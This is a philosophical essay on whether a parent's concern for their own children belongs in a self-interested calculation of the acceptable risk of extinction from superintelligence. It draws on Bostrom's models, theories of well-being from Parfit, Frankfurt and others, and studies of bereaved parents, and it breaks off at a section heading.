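# Whether concern for one's own children belongs in a self-interested reckoning of extinction risk

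## The gamble and the question about children

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, expect that it would kill everyone and want governments to ban it worldwide. Most arguments about that danger concern humanity as a whole, but a narrower one starts from one person's prospects. Everyone now alive is going to die, most within decades, and a superintelligence that turned out well might cure disease and ageing. A person who cared only about their own life might therefore accept a sizeable risk of human extinction for a chance to live much longer.

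Many of the people who would face this gamble have children, who would face it too. Whether concern for those children belongs in a parent's self-interested reckoning depends partly on what self-interest is, and philosophers disagreed about that long before anyone worried about AI.

### Forty years or 1,400

Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the simplest numerical version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live, on average, if nobody ever builds superintelligence. (He rounds the difference between world life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30.) He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. At that rate, a person could expect to live about 1/0.0007, or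 1,400, more years.

The choice is then between never launching and launching at once, with a probability *x* that everyone dies immediately. "Launch" means the moment at which superintelligent AI goes into use, which Bostrom treats as a single event while granting that the real process may be gradual. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

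That 97% is the acceptable risk, meaning the highest probability of extinction at which a gamble still raises expected value. Here, value means only years of life.

The general version has two more ingredients. Write *m*₀ for the mortality hazard without superintelligence (the yearly probability of dying, given that one is alive at the start of the year) and *m*₁ for the hazard after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for how good a year of life is in each case. Launching is then the better bet if

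*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after a launch were twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise to nearly 99%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, for a total of 60 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life were also twice as good.

The 97% figure depends on giving a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. Bostrom's later models, which cover when to launch as well as whether to, discount distant years, with 3% a year as the medium case. Applying that rate to the go/no-go choice adds 0.03 to each hazard and lowers the acceptable risk to about 44%. Bostrom also expects that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, so he tries a formula in which extra years count for less the more of them one has. Without discounting, and with the degree of curvature he takes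 from health economics, this lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%. Even 44% is an enormous risk of extinction to find acceptable, so the argument does not depend on the 97% figure.

### Who is on the operating table

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks surgery is a better comparison. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live some months without an operation, with a small but growing daily risk of death. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death that day but, if it works, gives the patient many more years in better health. Whether to operate depends on the patient's attitude to risk, how much they care about distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available if they wait. In Bostrom's comparison, the disease represents ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day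 and which the roulette comparison leaves out.

The comparison with surgery works well for a patient with no dependants. A mother who dies during a bypass leaves her children alive. A failed launch kills them too, and a ten-year-old is a long way from needing to take that risk.

Bostrom counts the ten-year-old as a person with interests of their own, not as somebody's child. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view also counts the generations who might or might not come to exist, and on that view extinction looks far worse. Bostrom uses the person-affecting view as one of several perspectives and does not endorse it all things considered. Nor does he think that his models alone support any particular policy.

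A person-affecting view differs from selfishness because it gives equal weight to every living person's years. Both lead to the same 97% here because everyone in the model has the same 40 years, the same 1,400 and the same fate.

Bostrom remarks that the risk figure can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. For someone who counts only their own years, a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of the world. For a mother of two, the second case carries about a one in six chance that she survives and loses at least one of her children, which cannot happen in the first. If that difference matters to her, she cares about more than her own life expectancy.

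### Three ways a child can matter

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls this kind of value "prudential value" and distinguishes it from moral and aesthetic value. Giving to charity, for example, may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. A person's prudential, or self-interested, reasons are those based on their own well-being.

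A child can matter to a parent as a means to the parent's own well-being. Children keep their parents company and make them laugh, and some later drive them to hospital appointments. These are plainly prudential reasons for a parent to care about a child.

A child might also matter as a part of the parent's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* uses breakfast to illustrate the difference between a part and a means. The cereal, juice and coffee are parts of breakfast, while the spoons and glasses are only means of eating it. On this view, a flourishing child, or a close relationship with one, is like the cereal because it is part of what makes the parent's life go better, whether or not it leads to anything further.

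A parent may also care about a child for the child's own sake. The same article on altruism describes a parent who takes steps now so that his young children will prosper as adults, long after he has died. He wants things to go well for them, even though he won't be there to enjoy their prosperity and gets little satisfaction from his efforts today, since he cannot be confident they will work.

Most parents presumably care in all these ways at once. An act can have both selfish and unselfish motives, although no single motive can be both. A driver who slows down near a playground, for example, may be thinking of the children and of the penalty for hitting one.

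The three do different things to Bostrom's inequality. Suppose that a daughter's company makes every year of her father's life half as good again, and would go on doing so after a successful launch. Then *q*₀ and *q*₁ both rise by half, their ratio stays where it was, and the acceptable risk is still 97%. A child who matters only as a steady source of joy makes no difference to the gamble at all! If the child's flourishing is part of the father's good, it still enters through the value of his own life, though no longer only through how his years feel to him. Concern for the daughter's own sake is another matter, because it puts her years into the sum alongside his, and the formula as Bostrom writes it has no place for them. (Could her flourishing go in twice, once as part of his good and once for her sake? That is less clear than it may seem. Something can be good for two people, but a father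 who enters it under both heads should at least notice that he has done so.)

Whether a child can be part of a parent's well-being, and not merely a cause of it, depends on what well-being is. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go better or worse. On this view, how good a year was for someone depends only on what it was like to live through it.

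According to desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires, or some class of them, are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the desired thing actually happens, so a man who wants to write a great novel and falsely believes he has written one has not got what he wanted, however pleased he feels.

According to objective-list theory, some things, such as close relationships or achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Its defenders disagree about what belongs on the list, which may include pleasure.

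Concern for others can also be partial or impartial. Partial concern is care for particular people for their own sake, because of one's relationship to them. Impartial concern gives equal weight to everyone's equal interests, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described as taking the point of view of the universe. Ordinary moral thinking does not treat all partial concern as selfish. Most people believe that parents have a duty to take special care of their own children, and a father who regarded his son as merely one child among millions would strike them, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), as "highly eccentric if not monstrous". So a mother who includes her daughter's years in the reckoning for the daughter's sake may be acting unselfishly, and as morality expects of her, without being impartial or having worked out what is best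 for the world.

### Naming the concern and acting on it

Whether a parent's stake in a child's survival is a matter of self-interest is a question of classification. It is easily confused with the practical question of whether the parent should count that stake when deciding what risk to accept, and how heavily.

Bostrom classifies the same case in two ways. In a footnote, he mentions that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a less aggressive timeline than would be best given their own prospects, and he gives this as a reason why people's stated preferences can depart from what is narrowly prudent for them. A few pages later, under the heading "Other-focused prudential concerns", he uses an old person who would like to wait for the grandchildren's sake as an example of what prudential interest includes on an expanded conception. The two passages are consistent because the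 first is about narrow prudence and the second about an expanded conception of it, but the grandparent wants the same thing for the same reason in both.

Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, gives an example of deciding what to do without settling whether it is in one's own interest. She stays up all night sewing her daughter a butterfly costume, so that the wings will stand out at a good angle in the next day's Halloween parade. She does not believe that losing the sleep is better for her, that she has a duty to sew, or that the costume is the best thing she could do for the world. She acts out of love, and she argues that such "reasons of love" are a distinct kind of reason, which philosophers distort when they treat them as reasons of self-interest or morality. She later adds that she neither knows nor cares whether it is best for her to put so much energy into making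 her daughter happy.

One can accept Wolf's example but reject her classification of it, because a person may be wrong about what her own well-being consists in. Someone absorbed in philosophy may insist that she pursues it because the problems are deep and not for her own good. As the article on altruism points out, the pursuit may still be a component of her good. An objective-list theorist could say the same to Wolf about the night spent sewing the costume.

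Wolf's argument permits a mother to include her daughter's years in the reckoning, but it doesn't settle whether one of those years should count for half as much as one of her own, the same, or more. Wolf argues that acting for someone worth loving can be perfectly justified even when it is best neither for oneself nor for the world. But she accepts that love can be out of proportion to its object, as when a woman gives up her career, her home and her friendships to follow a man who does not deserve her.

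A rational egoist does have to decide first whether concern for his child counts as self-interest. *Egoism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines rational egoism as the claim that an action is rational if and only if it maximises one's self-interest. For a parent who believes this, anything about the child that falls outside his self-interest gives him no reason to turn the gamble down. He could bring it back in by counting whatever he wants as part of his self-interest, but then a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others is also acting selfishly, and the word no longer distinguishes selfish people from unselfish ones.

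## Whether a child's good is part of the parent's own good

A parent's feelings usually depend on how their child is doing. When a boy falls seriously ill, his mother worries, sleeps badly and misses work, so his illness is bad for her on every theory of well-being. Testing whether his health is part of her good, or only a cause of it, requires imagining that he falls ill and she never hears about it.

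*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes three imagined cases in which someone never learns what happened to a person he cared about. In the first, Parfit meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to get well. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowing.

In the second case, Parfit is an exile who cannot communicate with his children. He wants their lives to go well, but an avalanche kills one of them and he never finds out.

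In the third case, the father is also an exile. Before he left, he tried to give his children the right education, good habits and psychological strength. One child's education leaves him unemployable, another has a mental breakdown and a third becomes a petty thief. Their father's mistakes partly caused these failures, which he never learns about.

### When the news never arrives

To a hedonist, none of this affects how well Parfit's life goes, because his days feel the same whether or not the stranger recovers or the avalanche kills his child, and however badly his other children turn out.

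Hedonists can still find plenty of value in children. Parfit's list of ordinary pleasures includes knowing that one's child is happy, satisfying an intense thirst and reading a tragedy. He doubts that these share any distinctive feeling, and suggests that they are all pleasures because people want them while they are having them. On this view, which he calls preference-hedonism, a mother who would rather lie awake worrying about her son than take a pill and forget him may be better off awake. Parfit takes a more extreme example from the philosopher James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. But only the mother's preferences about her own states of mind count, so a forged letter from a dead son would do her as much good as a real letter from a living one, for as long as she believed it.

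Counting experiences other than pleasure as part of a person's good does not change the exile's case. Kraut (2024) holds that love and accomplishment make a life go well as experiences, and so are better described as feelings of loving and being loved and a sense of accomplishment. An exile whose child died last winter could still have all of these about the child if news of the death had not arrived.

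Hedonists can accept that the exile cares about more than how well his own life goes. He would be horrified to learn of the avalanche, and might have given his life to prevent it. They can also say that the child's death is terrible because of what it does to the child. This seems to me the most attractive thing about hedonism here, since it lets us take the father's love seriously without counting everything he loves as a benefit to him.

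### Desires about one's own life

Desire theory may appeal more to anyone who thinks the forged letter is a poor substitute for a living son, because it matters on this theory whether people's desires are really fulfilled. The simplest version, which Parfit calls the unrestricted theory, counts all of a person's desires. It implies that the avalanche is bad for the exile, because he wanted his child to live and do well. The failed upbringing is bad for him in two ways, because he wanted his children to flourish and wanted to raise them well. But the theory also implies that the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's life go better, and Parfit rejects it for that reason. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, calls this the problem of remote desires and thinks nobody has found a generally accepted solution.

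Parfit's own solution is success theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. It is broader than preference-hedonism because one's life includes more than one's states of mind. Someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him is worse off if they do, even if he never suspects it.

Success theory counts only desires about one's own life, so the stranger's recovery doesn't make Parfit's life better, and the avalanche that kills the exile's child doesn't make the exile's life worse. The exile might rephrase his desire as wanting to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well. Parfit replies that this is still not really a desire about the exile's own life. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change, meaning a change in what one can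 truly say about something without any real change in the thing itself. The rephrased desire makes the child's death a fact about the exile only in this sense.

The failed upbringing is different because the father wanted to do something. He wanted to be a successful parent, and how his children turn out helps to determine whether he was one. Their troubles are bad for him to the extent that they result from his mistakes. If one of them had turned to theft purely because of the friends he made at thirty, a success theorist would have no such failure to enter against the father. (Parfit thinks that the failure would count even if the children's lives went wrong only after their father's death, a claim that matters for parents and children who die at the same moment.)

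So a son's petty thieving can make his father's life go worse, while another son's death in an avalanche does not. Success theorists are judging how well the father did in a part of life he cared about, though their answer would sound perverse as a ranking of the sons' misfortunes.

### Whether Parfit draws the line in the right place

The comparison with Confucius is less convincing than it looks. A woman whose husband dies on an expedition becomes a widow at that moment, even if she is far away and doesn't know. Nothing inside her has changed, but many people would say that something bad has happened to her. She had built much of her life around her husband, as parents do around their children, whereas Confucius had no connection with Parfit's cheek.

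Heathwood gives a more everyday counterexample to success theory. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want many things in their own lives, and that desire is as important a part of who they are. A win seems to be a good thing in such a supporter's life, yet success theory implies that the win itself doesn't benefit them. If a football result can be good for a supporter, it would be odd to deny that a daughter's recovery from leukaemia can be good for her parent.

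Heathwood's example does not settle the avalanche case, however, because supporters usually see the match or hear the score. If a supporter died on a desert island without learning that his team had won the cup, it would be much less obvious that the victory had benefited him. The example is good evidence that a person can benefit from something that is not about their own life, but weaker evidence that they can do so without ever knowing about it.

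A success theorist can also count more as part of a parent's own good than the avalanche case suggests, because the exile in that case is no longer bringing up his child. Suppose instead that the avalanche kills a ten-year-old girl on a school trip, and that her mother wanted above all to raise her to adulthood. That desire is about the mother's own life, just as a novelist's desire to finish a novel is about the novelist's. If a fire destroys the manuscript, the novelist's project fails even though the novelist made no mistake, and the mother's project fails in the same way. On this reasoning, the interrupted upbringing counts, but the years the girl would have lived at fifty or sixty count only if her mother's aims included preparing her for them.

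This reading is natural on the "global" version of success theory, which Parfit prefers. That version counts only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole, and bringing up a child looks like such a part. The "summative" version adds up all of someone's fulfilled and unfulfilled desires about their life, including a father's wish that the baby would sleep until six. Heathwood finds Parfit's definition obscure and defends the summative version.

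Mark Overvold proposed a stricter restriction to make room for self-sacrifice within a desire theory. He counted only desires for states of affairs that can obtain at a given time only if the person exists at that time. A daughter can flourish after her father dies, so his desire that she flourish does not count. His desire to be with her while she flourishes can still count, since that requires him to exist.

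Even the unrestricted theory gives children a less secure place than it first appears to. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which you want, on condition that you never see your family again. A pill will gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one. Because more of your desires would then come true, Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, although he would not choose it himself. On this view, her children's flourishing benefits a mother only while she wants it, so a pill that removed the desire would also remove the benefit.

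Objective-list theorists avoid that result by separating what is good for a person from what the person wants. Parfit's sample list includes "having children and being a good parent", along with knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. Having children and being a good parent don't require that the child flourish, since a woman can be an excellent parent to a son with a painful and incurable disease. If close relationships are also on the list, the avalanche may deprive the exile of one without his knowledge, provided that a father who cannot even write to his child still has a relationship to lose. The failed upbringing also counts against him, at least if his mistakes made him a worse parent and were not just bad luck. No objective-list theorist includes the stranger's welfare among the things that are good for someone else.

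### Children as other selves

A much older idea is that parents fare well or badly with their children because the children are, in some sense, parts of them. Aristotle writes in Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that parents love their children "as being a part of themselves", and he calls children "a sort of other selves" who exist separately. He argues that a product belongs to its producer, as a tooth or a hair belongs to a person, more than the producer belongs to the product. He adds that parents love their children from birth, whereas children come to love their parents only with time and understanding.

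A parent writing in The Point's *Quiet Time* describes the idea more physically, comparing a baby's congested whimpers to "sensations from a phantom limb". But something can belong to someone without being part of how well their life goes. For example, a tooth my dentist pulled last year was mine, but what has happened to it since doesn't affect how well my life goes.

Later in the same chapter, Aristotle more usefully calls children a good common to both parents, and says that this common good holds a couple together. This places the child among the parents' goods, but he does not work out there how a parent is affected when a child's life goes badly where the parent cannot see it.

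Harry Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, connects the child's good to the parent's through love instead of origin. He understands love as a disinterested concern for the flourishing of what one loves, and he thinks that parents' love for infants and small children comes closest to a pure example. Love, on his account, consists mainly in how a person's will works, and less in feelings or beliefs. A lover takes the beloved's interests as reasons for acting, cannot simply decide to stop loving, and would not accept a substitute. Frankfurt says that a lover also identifies with the beloved, so that the beloved's interests become his own, and he benefits when they prosper and is harmed when they do not.

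This gives a desire theorist a way to tell a child from a stranger, which the unrestricted theory lacked. Someone who wants to help the sick may be content to help any sick person, but a father wants this particular child to live, and no other child's recovery would make up for losing her. Because Frankfurt locates love in the will, it would be natural for him to treat the avalanche as a harm to the exile even if the exile feels nothing.

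Frankfurt's step from what is important to a person to what is good for them is doubtful. A father who loves his daughter cares how she fares, but it does not obviously follow that he fares well when she does. Frankfurt also allows that people can love countries, traditions and ideals. If whatever is good for what we love is also good for us, a man who loves justice is better off whenever a court he has never heard of reaches the right verdict, which brings back much of the problem of remote desires. Frankfurt does accept that lover and beloved can never have entirely the same interests, because the lover always cares about other things too, so even on his view a daughter's good is only part of her father's.

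Robert Nozick describes a closer union in "Love's Bond", a chapter of his 1989 book *The Examined Life*. Heaton and Roige Mas (2014), in *The Metaphysics of Love*, summarise his view of romantic love as a bonding of well-being, decisions and moods that turns two people into a new entity, a "we". Nozick says each partner transfers some well-being to a joint pool. Smith (2011), in *Romantic Love*, takes this to mean that each partner gives up some capacity to fare well or badly independently of the other. He points out that it can't mean making oneself worse off so that the couple can be better off. On his reading, one partner can fare only so well while things go badly for the two together.

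Nozick was writing about couples, and not all of his account applies to parents. Partners pool the right to make certain decisions, but a newborn can't make decisions, so its parents make them all. Well-being is also shared unequally. A mother may be worse off because her toddler is ill, while the toddler is unaffected by her failure to get a promotion. Smith notes that close business or creative partners can also form a "we", so the relationship need not be romantic. A parent and an adult daughter might come close to the full arrangement, but with a baby it would have to be one-sided.

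Alan Soble objects that if a lover takes over the beloved's interests as her own, she no longer cares about them for the beloved's sake. As Bennett Helm explains in *Personal Love and Intimacy*, Soble thinks that caring and making sacrifices for someone else requires the two people's interests to be distinguishable. Frankfurt answers part of this objection by arguing that loving someone is good for the lover, but only if the lover is selfless about it, because otherwise there is no love to benefit from. A man who tells a woman that loving her gives his life meaning is not admitting that he uses her. Frankfurt's reply shows that a father can benefit from loving his daughter without loving her for the benefit. It leaves open whether each good thing that happens to her also benefits him.

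### What a parent gets from being a parent

Frankfurt distinguishes how important his children are from how important loving them is to him, and says that his life improved significantly when he began to love them. That benefit came from loving them, whether or not they did especially well.

William Lauinger's *A Framework for Understanding Parental Well-Being* (2015) divides the benefits and costs of being a parent into four categories. Affect is how good or bad life feels. Friendship covers any deep personal relationship, including those within families. Accomplishment includes raising children well. Perspective is having one's thoughts and feelings in line with what really matters.

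Affect is the least promising of these for parents. Lauinger discusses a study in which 909 working women in Texas, not all of them mothers, rated how they had felt during each episode of the previous day. Of sixteen activities, looking after children ranked second for negative feelings, behind work. For positive feelings, it ranked above only four: using a computer, housework, working and commuting. Other researchers have found parents happier than this, including in their moment-to-moment reports, but could not rule out that happier people are more likely to have children. Lauinger thinks most social scientists regard parenthood as not particularly satisfying in this respect.

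White and Dolan asked people how pleasant and how rewarding their activities were. People rated time with children as less pleasant than watching television, resting or eating, but more rewarding. Only work was significantly more rewarding than time with children. Lauinger takes this to suggest that parents gain something other than pleasant feelings. Some psychologists argue that parents exaggerate the rewards of parenthood, perhaps because evolution or culture encourages them to. Lauinger replies that parents need not be under an illusion unless well-being consists only of pleasant feelings.

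A hedonist will say that friendship and accomplishment are good only because they usually lead to pleasure. Lauinger answers with the example of an academic who has a bad fight with her spouse in the morning, goes to work feeling very low and makes real progress on research that she wants to do for its own sake. The progress brings her no pleasure, but she still seems to have gained something from it. Lauinger admits that hedonists may not share this intuition. Perhaps they could also say that she will enjoy the progress tomorrow.

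Parenthood also has drawbacks under the other headings. Couples with children tend to be less satisfied with their marriages, and parents see less of their friends. Lauinger's mother wanted to be a paediatrician but settled for general practice because the further training took too long to combine with marriage and children. Children often improve a parent's perspective, but some parents become so absorbed in their own family that they forget that billions of other people matter equally.

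The four elements depend on the child's flourishing to very different degrees. How a parent feels depends on what they see and believe. A relationship can deepen while a child is doing badly, as when a depressed daughter moves home and grows closer to her father. A parent can gain perspective from a child who is neither thriving nor struggling. Accomplishment depends more on the child's flourishing, because raising a child well normally involves the child's turning out well, but the parent gets credit only for their own contribution. Lauinger was astonished to hear his five-year-old sound out the word "announcement", which he calls a large accomplishment by his wife, who had been teaching her to read. This accomplishment makes his wife better off. Lauinger was delighted, and presumably wants his daughter to read as much as his wife does, but he gains little accomplishment of his own.

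The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift hold that the relationship with a child gives parents a distinctive good, which friends and partners cannot replace. In this loving and intimate relationship, the parent acts as a fiduciary, someone who has authority over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Reshef, in a doctoral thesis on justice in the family, also describes an intimate fiduciary relationship, but finds its distinctive value in a sense of continuity, as parents pass on beliefs, practices and more idiosyncratic traits to their children. In both accounts, the child's interests guide what a good parent does, but the good that the parent receives is the relationship, which does not automatically include the child's later success.

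### An estranged son and an adopted daughter

Suppose a man's son broke off contact at twenty-five. The son is now fifty, happily married and good at a job he loves, and his father knows none of this. According to hedonism, the father gains nothing from his son's happiness. According to the unrestricted desire theory, it benefits him a great deal if he still wants his son to be happy, but not if he has become too bitter to want that.

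On a success theory, whether the son's thriving counts as his father's success depends on why he is thriving. If he learned patience and self-respect at home, his father succeeded at something he probably cared about, but if he thrives because he got away, that is evidence of his father's failure. Most real cases must be a mixture. Lauinger's category of accomplishment works similarly, while under his category of friendship the father has simply lost a relationship he once had.

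For Brighouse and Swift, too, the father no longer has the relationship, whatever good it did him in earlier years. He and his son no longer form what Nozick calls a "we", though he may still long to restore it. Smith thinks that such a desire can persist in romantic love when circumstances make the union impossible, but wanting to share someone's well-being is different from sharing it. The father benefits most on Frankfurt's account, in which love does not depend on being returned, so his son's happiness benefits him as long as he loves his son.

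An adopted daughter whom her parents have raised since birth is a simpler case for nearly everyone. Her parents can enjoy her company, want her to flourish, bring her up well and love her just as they could a biological child. Lauinger has one adopted daughter and two biological ones, and none of his four elements depends on whether a child is adopted. Frankfurt says that he loved his children before he knew much about their personal characteristics, and adoptive parents can say the same. They can also have most of the continuity Reshef describes, because parents can pass on beliefs and habits without passing on genes.

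Only Aristotle's argument from production is hard to apply to an adopted child. If children belong to their parents as teeth and hair belong to the person who grew them, an adopted child belongs to the couple who conceived her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* reports that most contemporary philosophers reject the idea that children are their parents' property. Aristotle's claim sounds uncomfortably close to that idea, although he was explaining affection, not legal ownership. Other parts of his chapter fit adoptive parents better. He says that children owe their parents for nourishment and education from birth, as well as for existence, and he attributes much of the friendship between siblings to their shared upbringing. An adoptive mother provides the nourishment and education, so if years of care make a child another self, she has as good a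 claim as anyone to see the child that way.

### How much of the child's life counts

The theories differ in what they add to the parent's own good:

| View | What enters the parent's own good |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | Only the parent's experience of the child |
| Unrestricted desire theory | The child's whole good, so far as the parent wants it |
| Success theory | The parent's success in bringing up the child |
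| Objective-list theory | Usually the relationship and being a good parent |
| Children as other selves | The child's whole good, if being part of the parent makes it the parent's good |
| Identification through love | The child's whole good, though never as the parent's only interest |
| Pooled well-being | The part of the child's good that the two of them share |
| Parenthood as a distinctive good | The relationship and the parent's role in it |

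These differences matter most for grown-up children. If a daughter's whole good is part of her father's, then every good year she might live after a successful launch could count in his reckoning. If only the relationship counts, then only the years in which both are alive and still have a relationship matter. If only his success as a parent counts, that is mostly settled by the time she leaves home. He would then have little of this kind left to lose from extinction if she is forty, but a good deal if she is ten. The exception is a father who helps bring the launch about, because knowingly taking part in a gamble that kills his daughter would mean failing her as a parent, whatever her age.

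## When parent and child die together

Parfit's exile never hears about the avalanche, but he goes on living, and a letter might still reach him. No news could reach a parent who died in a sudden extinction. Bostrom models a failed launch as "immediate universal death", so a mother would die at the same moment as her son, with no time to grieve. Ordinarily, a parent who loses a child lives on without the child, often for decades. If grief is what makes a child's death bad for a parent, the child's death in such an extinction would not be bad for the parent.

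We can test whether the son's death adds anything to his mother's own loss by holding her death fixed and varying what happens to him. Suppose that a failed launch kills her but spares her son, who grows up with his aunt. Then suppose that it kills them both. She loses the same years in both cases, including every year she would have spent with him. The second failure is obviously worse for the boy, but the question is whether it is also worse for her.

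### The argument from the absence of grief

Someone who thinks it is no worse for her could argue like this:

1. A child's death harms a parent only through what the parent experiences.
2. In a sudden extinction, the parent experiences nothing of the child's death.
3. So a self-interested parent may leave the child's death out of the reckoning.

If the argument works, a purely selfish mother can leave out only what her son himself would lose by dying. She would still count the joy she expects from his company, because a failed launch would take that from her along with the rest of her life.

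Nicholas Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) comes close to this argument. Decker argues that we will all die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and that the only plausible way to prevent this is to develop artificial general intelligence. He would develop it even at a substantial risk of extinction, which he calls "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He holds that dying is simply ceasing to experience, so that death can harm the living but the dead cannot mind it. He does not mention parents, but his view is easy to apply to them, since a sudden extinction leaves nobody alive for a death to harm.

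One reader, a fellow egoist without children, replied to Decker that it was hard to imagine a parent accepting both deaths on the ground that nobody would be left to feel sad. The reader called this hedonistic outlook sound and admitted having no argument that could talk Decker out of it, but doubted that many people share it.

That is probably right about parents, but a hedonist can answer, as in the exile's case, that what a parent cares about is not necessarily good for the parent.

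It is harder for Decker to give this answer. He reasons that whatever he chooses must be what he most prefers, given his constraints, and concludes that choosing it maximises his own well-being. By that standard, a father who buys life insurance is maximising his own well-being, even though he will never see the payout. The policy may also give him peace of mind, but so would a worthless policy if he never found out it was worthless. If his preferences about what happens after his death count when he buys insurance, they should also count when he considers extinction.

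Another problem with resting the argument on the thought that dead people don't mind is that they don't mind their own deaths either. If that made death harmless, the mother would lose nothing by dying tomorrow and would have no reason to gamble for 1,400 more years. Hedonists can avoid this problem by comparing whole lives. Heathwood (2025) explains in *Posthumous Harm* that, on the leading account of why death is bad, a death is bad for someone if they would have had a better life without it. The mother's death deprives her of decades of pleasure, while her son's death at the same moment doesn't change the total pleasure in her life. So the argument can work, but it depends on hedonism.

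### What grief costs a parent

In ordinary circumstances, grief is a large part of what a self-interested parent has to fear from a child's death. In *Death of parent, sibling, spouse, and child in a Swedish national sample* (2023), the odds of a stress reaction peaked three months after a child's death, with an odds ratio of about 31 for mothers and 42 for fathers, though the absolute rise was smaller for fathers. The odds ratio for major depression peaked at 5.3 for mothers, after six months, and at 4.5 for fathers, after three months. The deaths of parents, siblings and spouses raised both risks far less.

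Some bereaved parents also die sooner. A study of Danish national registers compared 21,062 parents who had lost a child, enrolled from 1980 to 1996, with 293,745 parents who had living children and similar families. During up to 18 years of follow-up, bereaved mothers died at 1.43 times the rate of the other mothers. Their rate of death from unnatural causes, including accidents and suicide, was nearly four times as high in the first three years. Bereaved fathers had only an early increase in unnatural deaths, to 1.57 times the rate of the other fathers.

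Bereaved families may differ from other families in ways that also affect how long parents live. *The mother's risk of premature death after child loss across two centuries* (2019) reduces this problem by comparing bereaved parents with their siblings who had not lost a child. Mortality was 7% higher for the mothers and 2% higher for the fathers, though the fathers' figure is compatible with no effect. Comparing bereaved parents with the wider population gave larger figures, so part of the Danish gap may reflect family background. But the effect was larger among parents born after 1930, who presumably include most of the Danish parents.

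Bostrom's average person has 40 years left. A mortality hazard 43% higher for the rest of that person's life would shorten it by about 12 years, and one 7% higher would shorten it by between two and three. Most of the loss to a hedonist must lie in how the remaining years feel.

Sudden extinction removes all of this, which gives hedonism an odd implication. If a boy is on a plane that is about to crash and his mother is at home, his death will spoil years of her life. If she is in the next seat, his death does her no harm beyond that of her own. Hedonists can still say that surviving him is better for her than dying with him, so long as the rest of her life contains more pleasure than pain. But they have to say that a danger to her son gives her a weaker selfish reason for concern once it threatens her as well.

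A mother dying after a car accident might even want a kind stranger to tell her that her dead son is alive. But that lie, like the forged letter, would not give her what she hopes for when she asks about him.

### Harm without experience

The first premise rests on a general principle that philosophers call the Experience Requirement: an event can be good or bad for someone only if it affects their experience. Standard hedonism implies this principle, as does any view, such as Kraut's, on which only experiences make a life go well. Other theories of well-being don't require it, and even one modified form of hedonism, which Heathwood mentions and credits to Fred Feldman, is inconsistent with it. On Feldman's version, only pleasures are good, but a pleasure's value depends on whether the thing enjoyed is true. A father who enjoys the thought that his daughter will grow up benefits less from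 that pleasure if she never does.

Thomas Nagel offers a well-known case against the requirement. A man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face, and he never suffers for it. Most people would not want to be that man. If he is unfortunate, people can be harmed by things they don't know about. The claim that events can harm people after they are dead goes further, and Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked, reject that claim.

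In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reports the common belief that good and evil exist for a dead man as much as for a living man who is unaware of them, and his examples include the fortunes of children and descendants. He thinks it would be odd for a dead man to become happy and wretched by turns as his descendants' luck changed, but also odd if their luck had no effect on him for at least some time. A chapter later, he allows that it may affect the dead, but too weakly to make a happy person unhappy or an unhappy person happy.

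On this view, if the launch killed both a mother who had lived well and her son, his death would add a little to her loss, but she would still have had a happy life. Aristotle's discount, which may be reasonable for a great-great-grandson's bankruptcy, is harder to accept for a ten-year-old who dies beside his mother.

Desire theory explains more directly how such a harm is possible. The mother wants her son to live, and he doesn't, which is bad for her whether or not she is alive to find out. Objective-list theorists can reach a similar answer in several ways. Heathwood notes that if false beliefs are bad for people, someone who dies wrongly expecting Quentin Tarantino to win an Oscar next year is slightly worse off for it. A mother who dies expecting her son to grow up also has a false belief, but that seems a strange way to explain the harm of losing him. The value of close relationships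 doesn't help much either, because her own death ends the relationship even if he survives. It would be more natural to put the fortunes of one's children on the list directly, as Aristotle's examples suggest.

### The bishop's son

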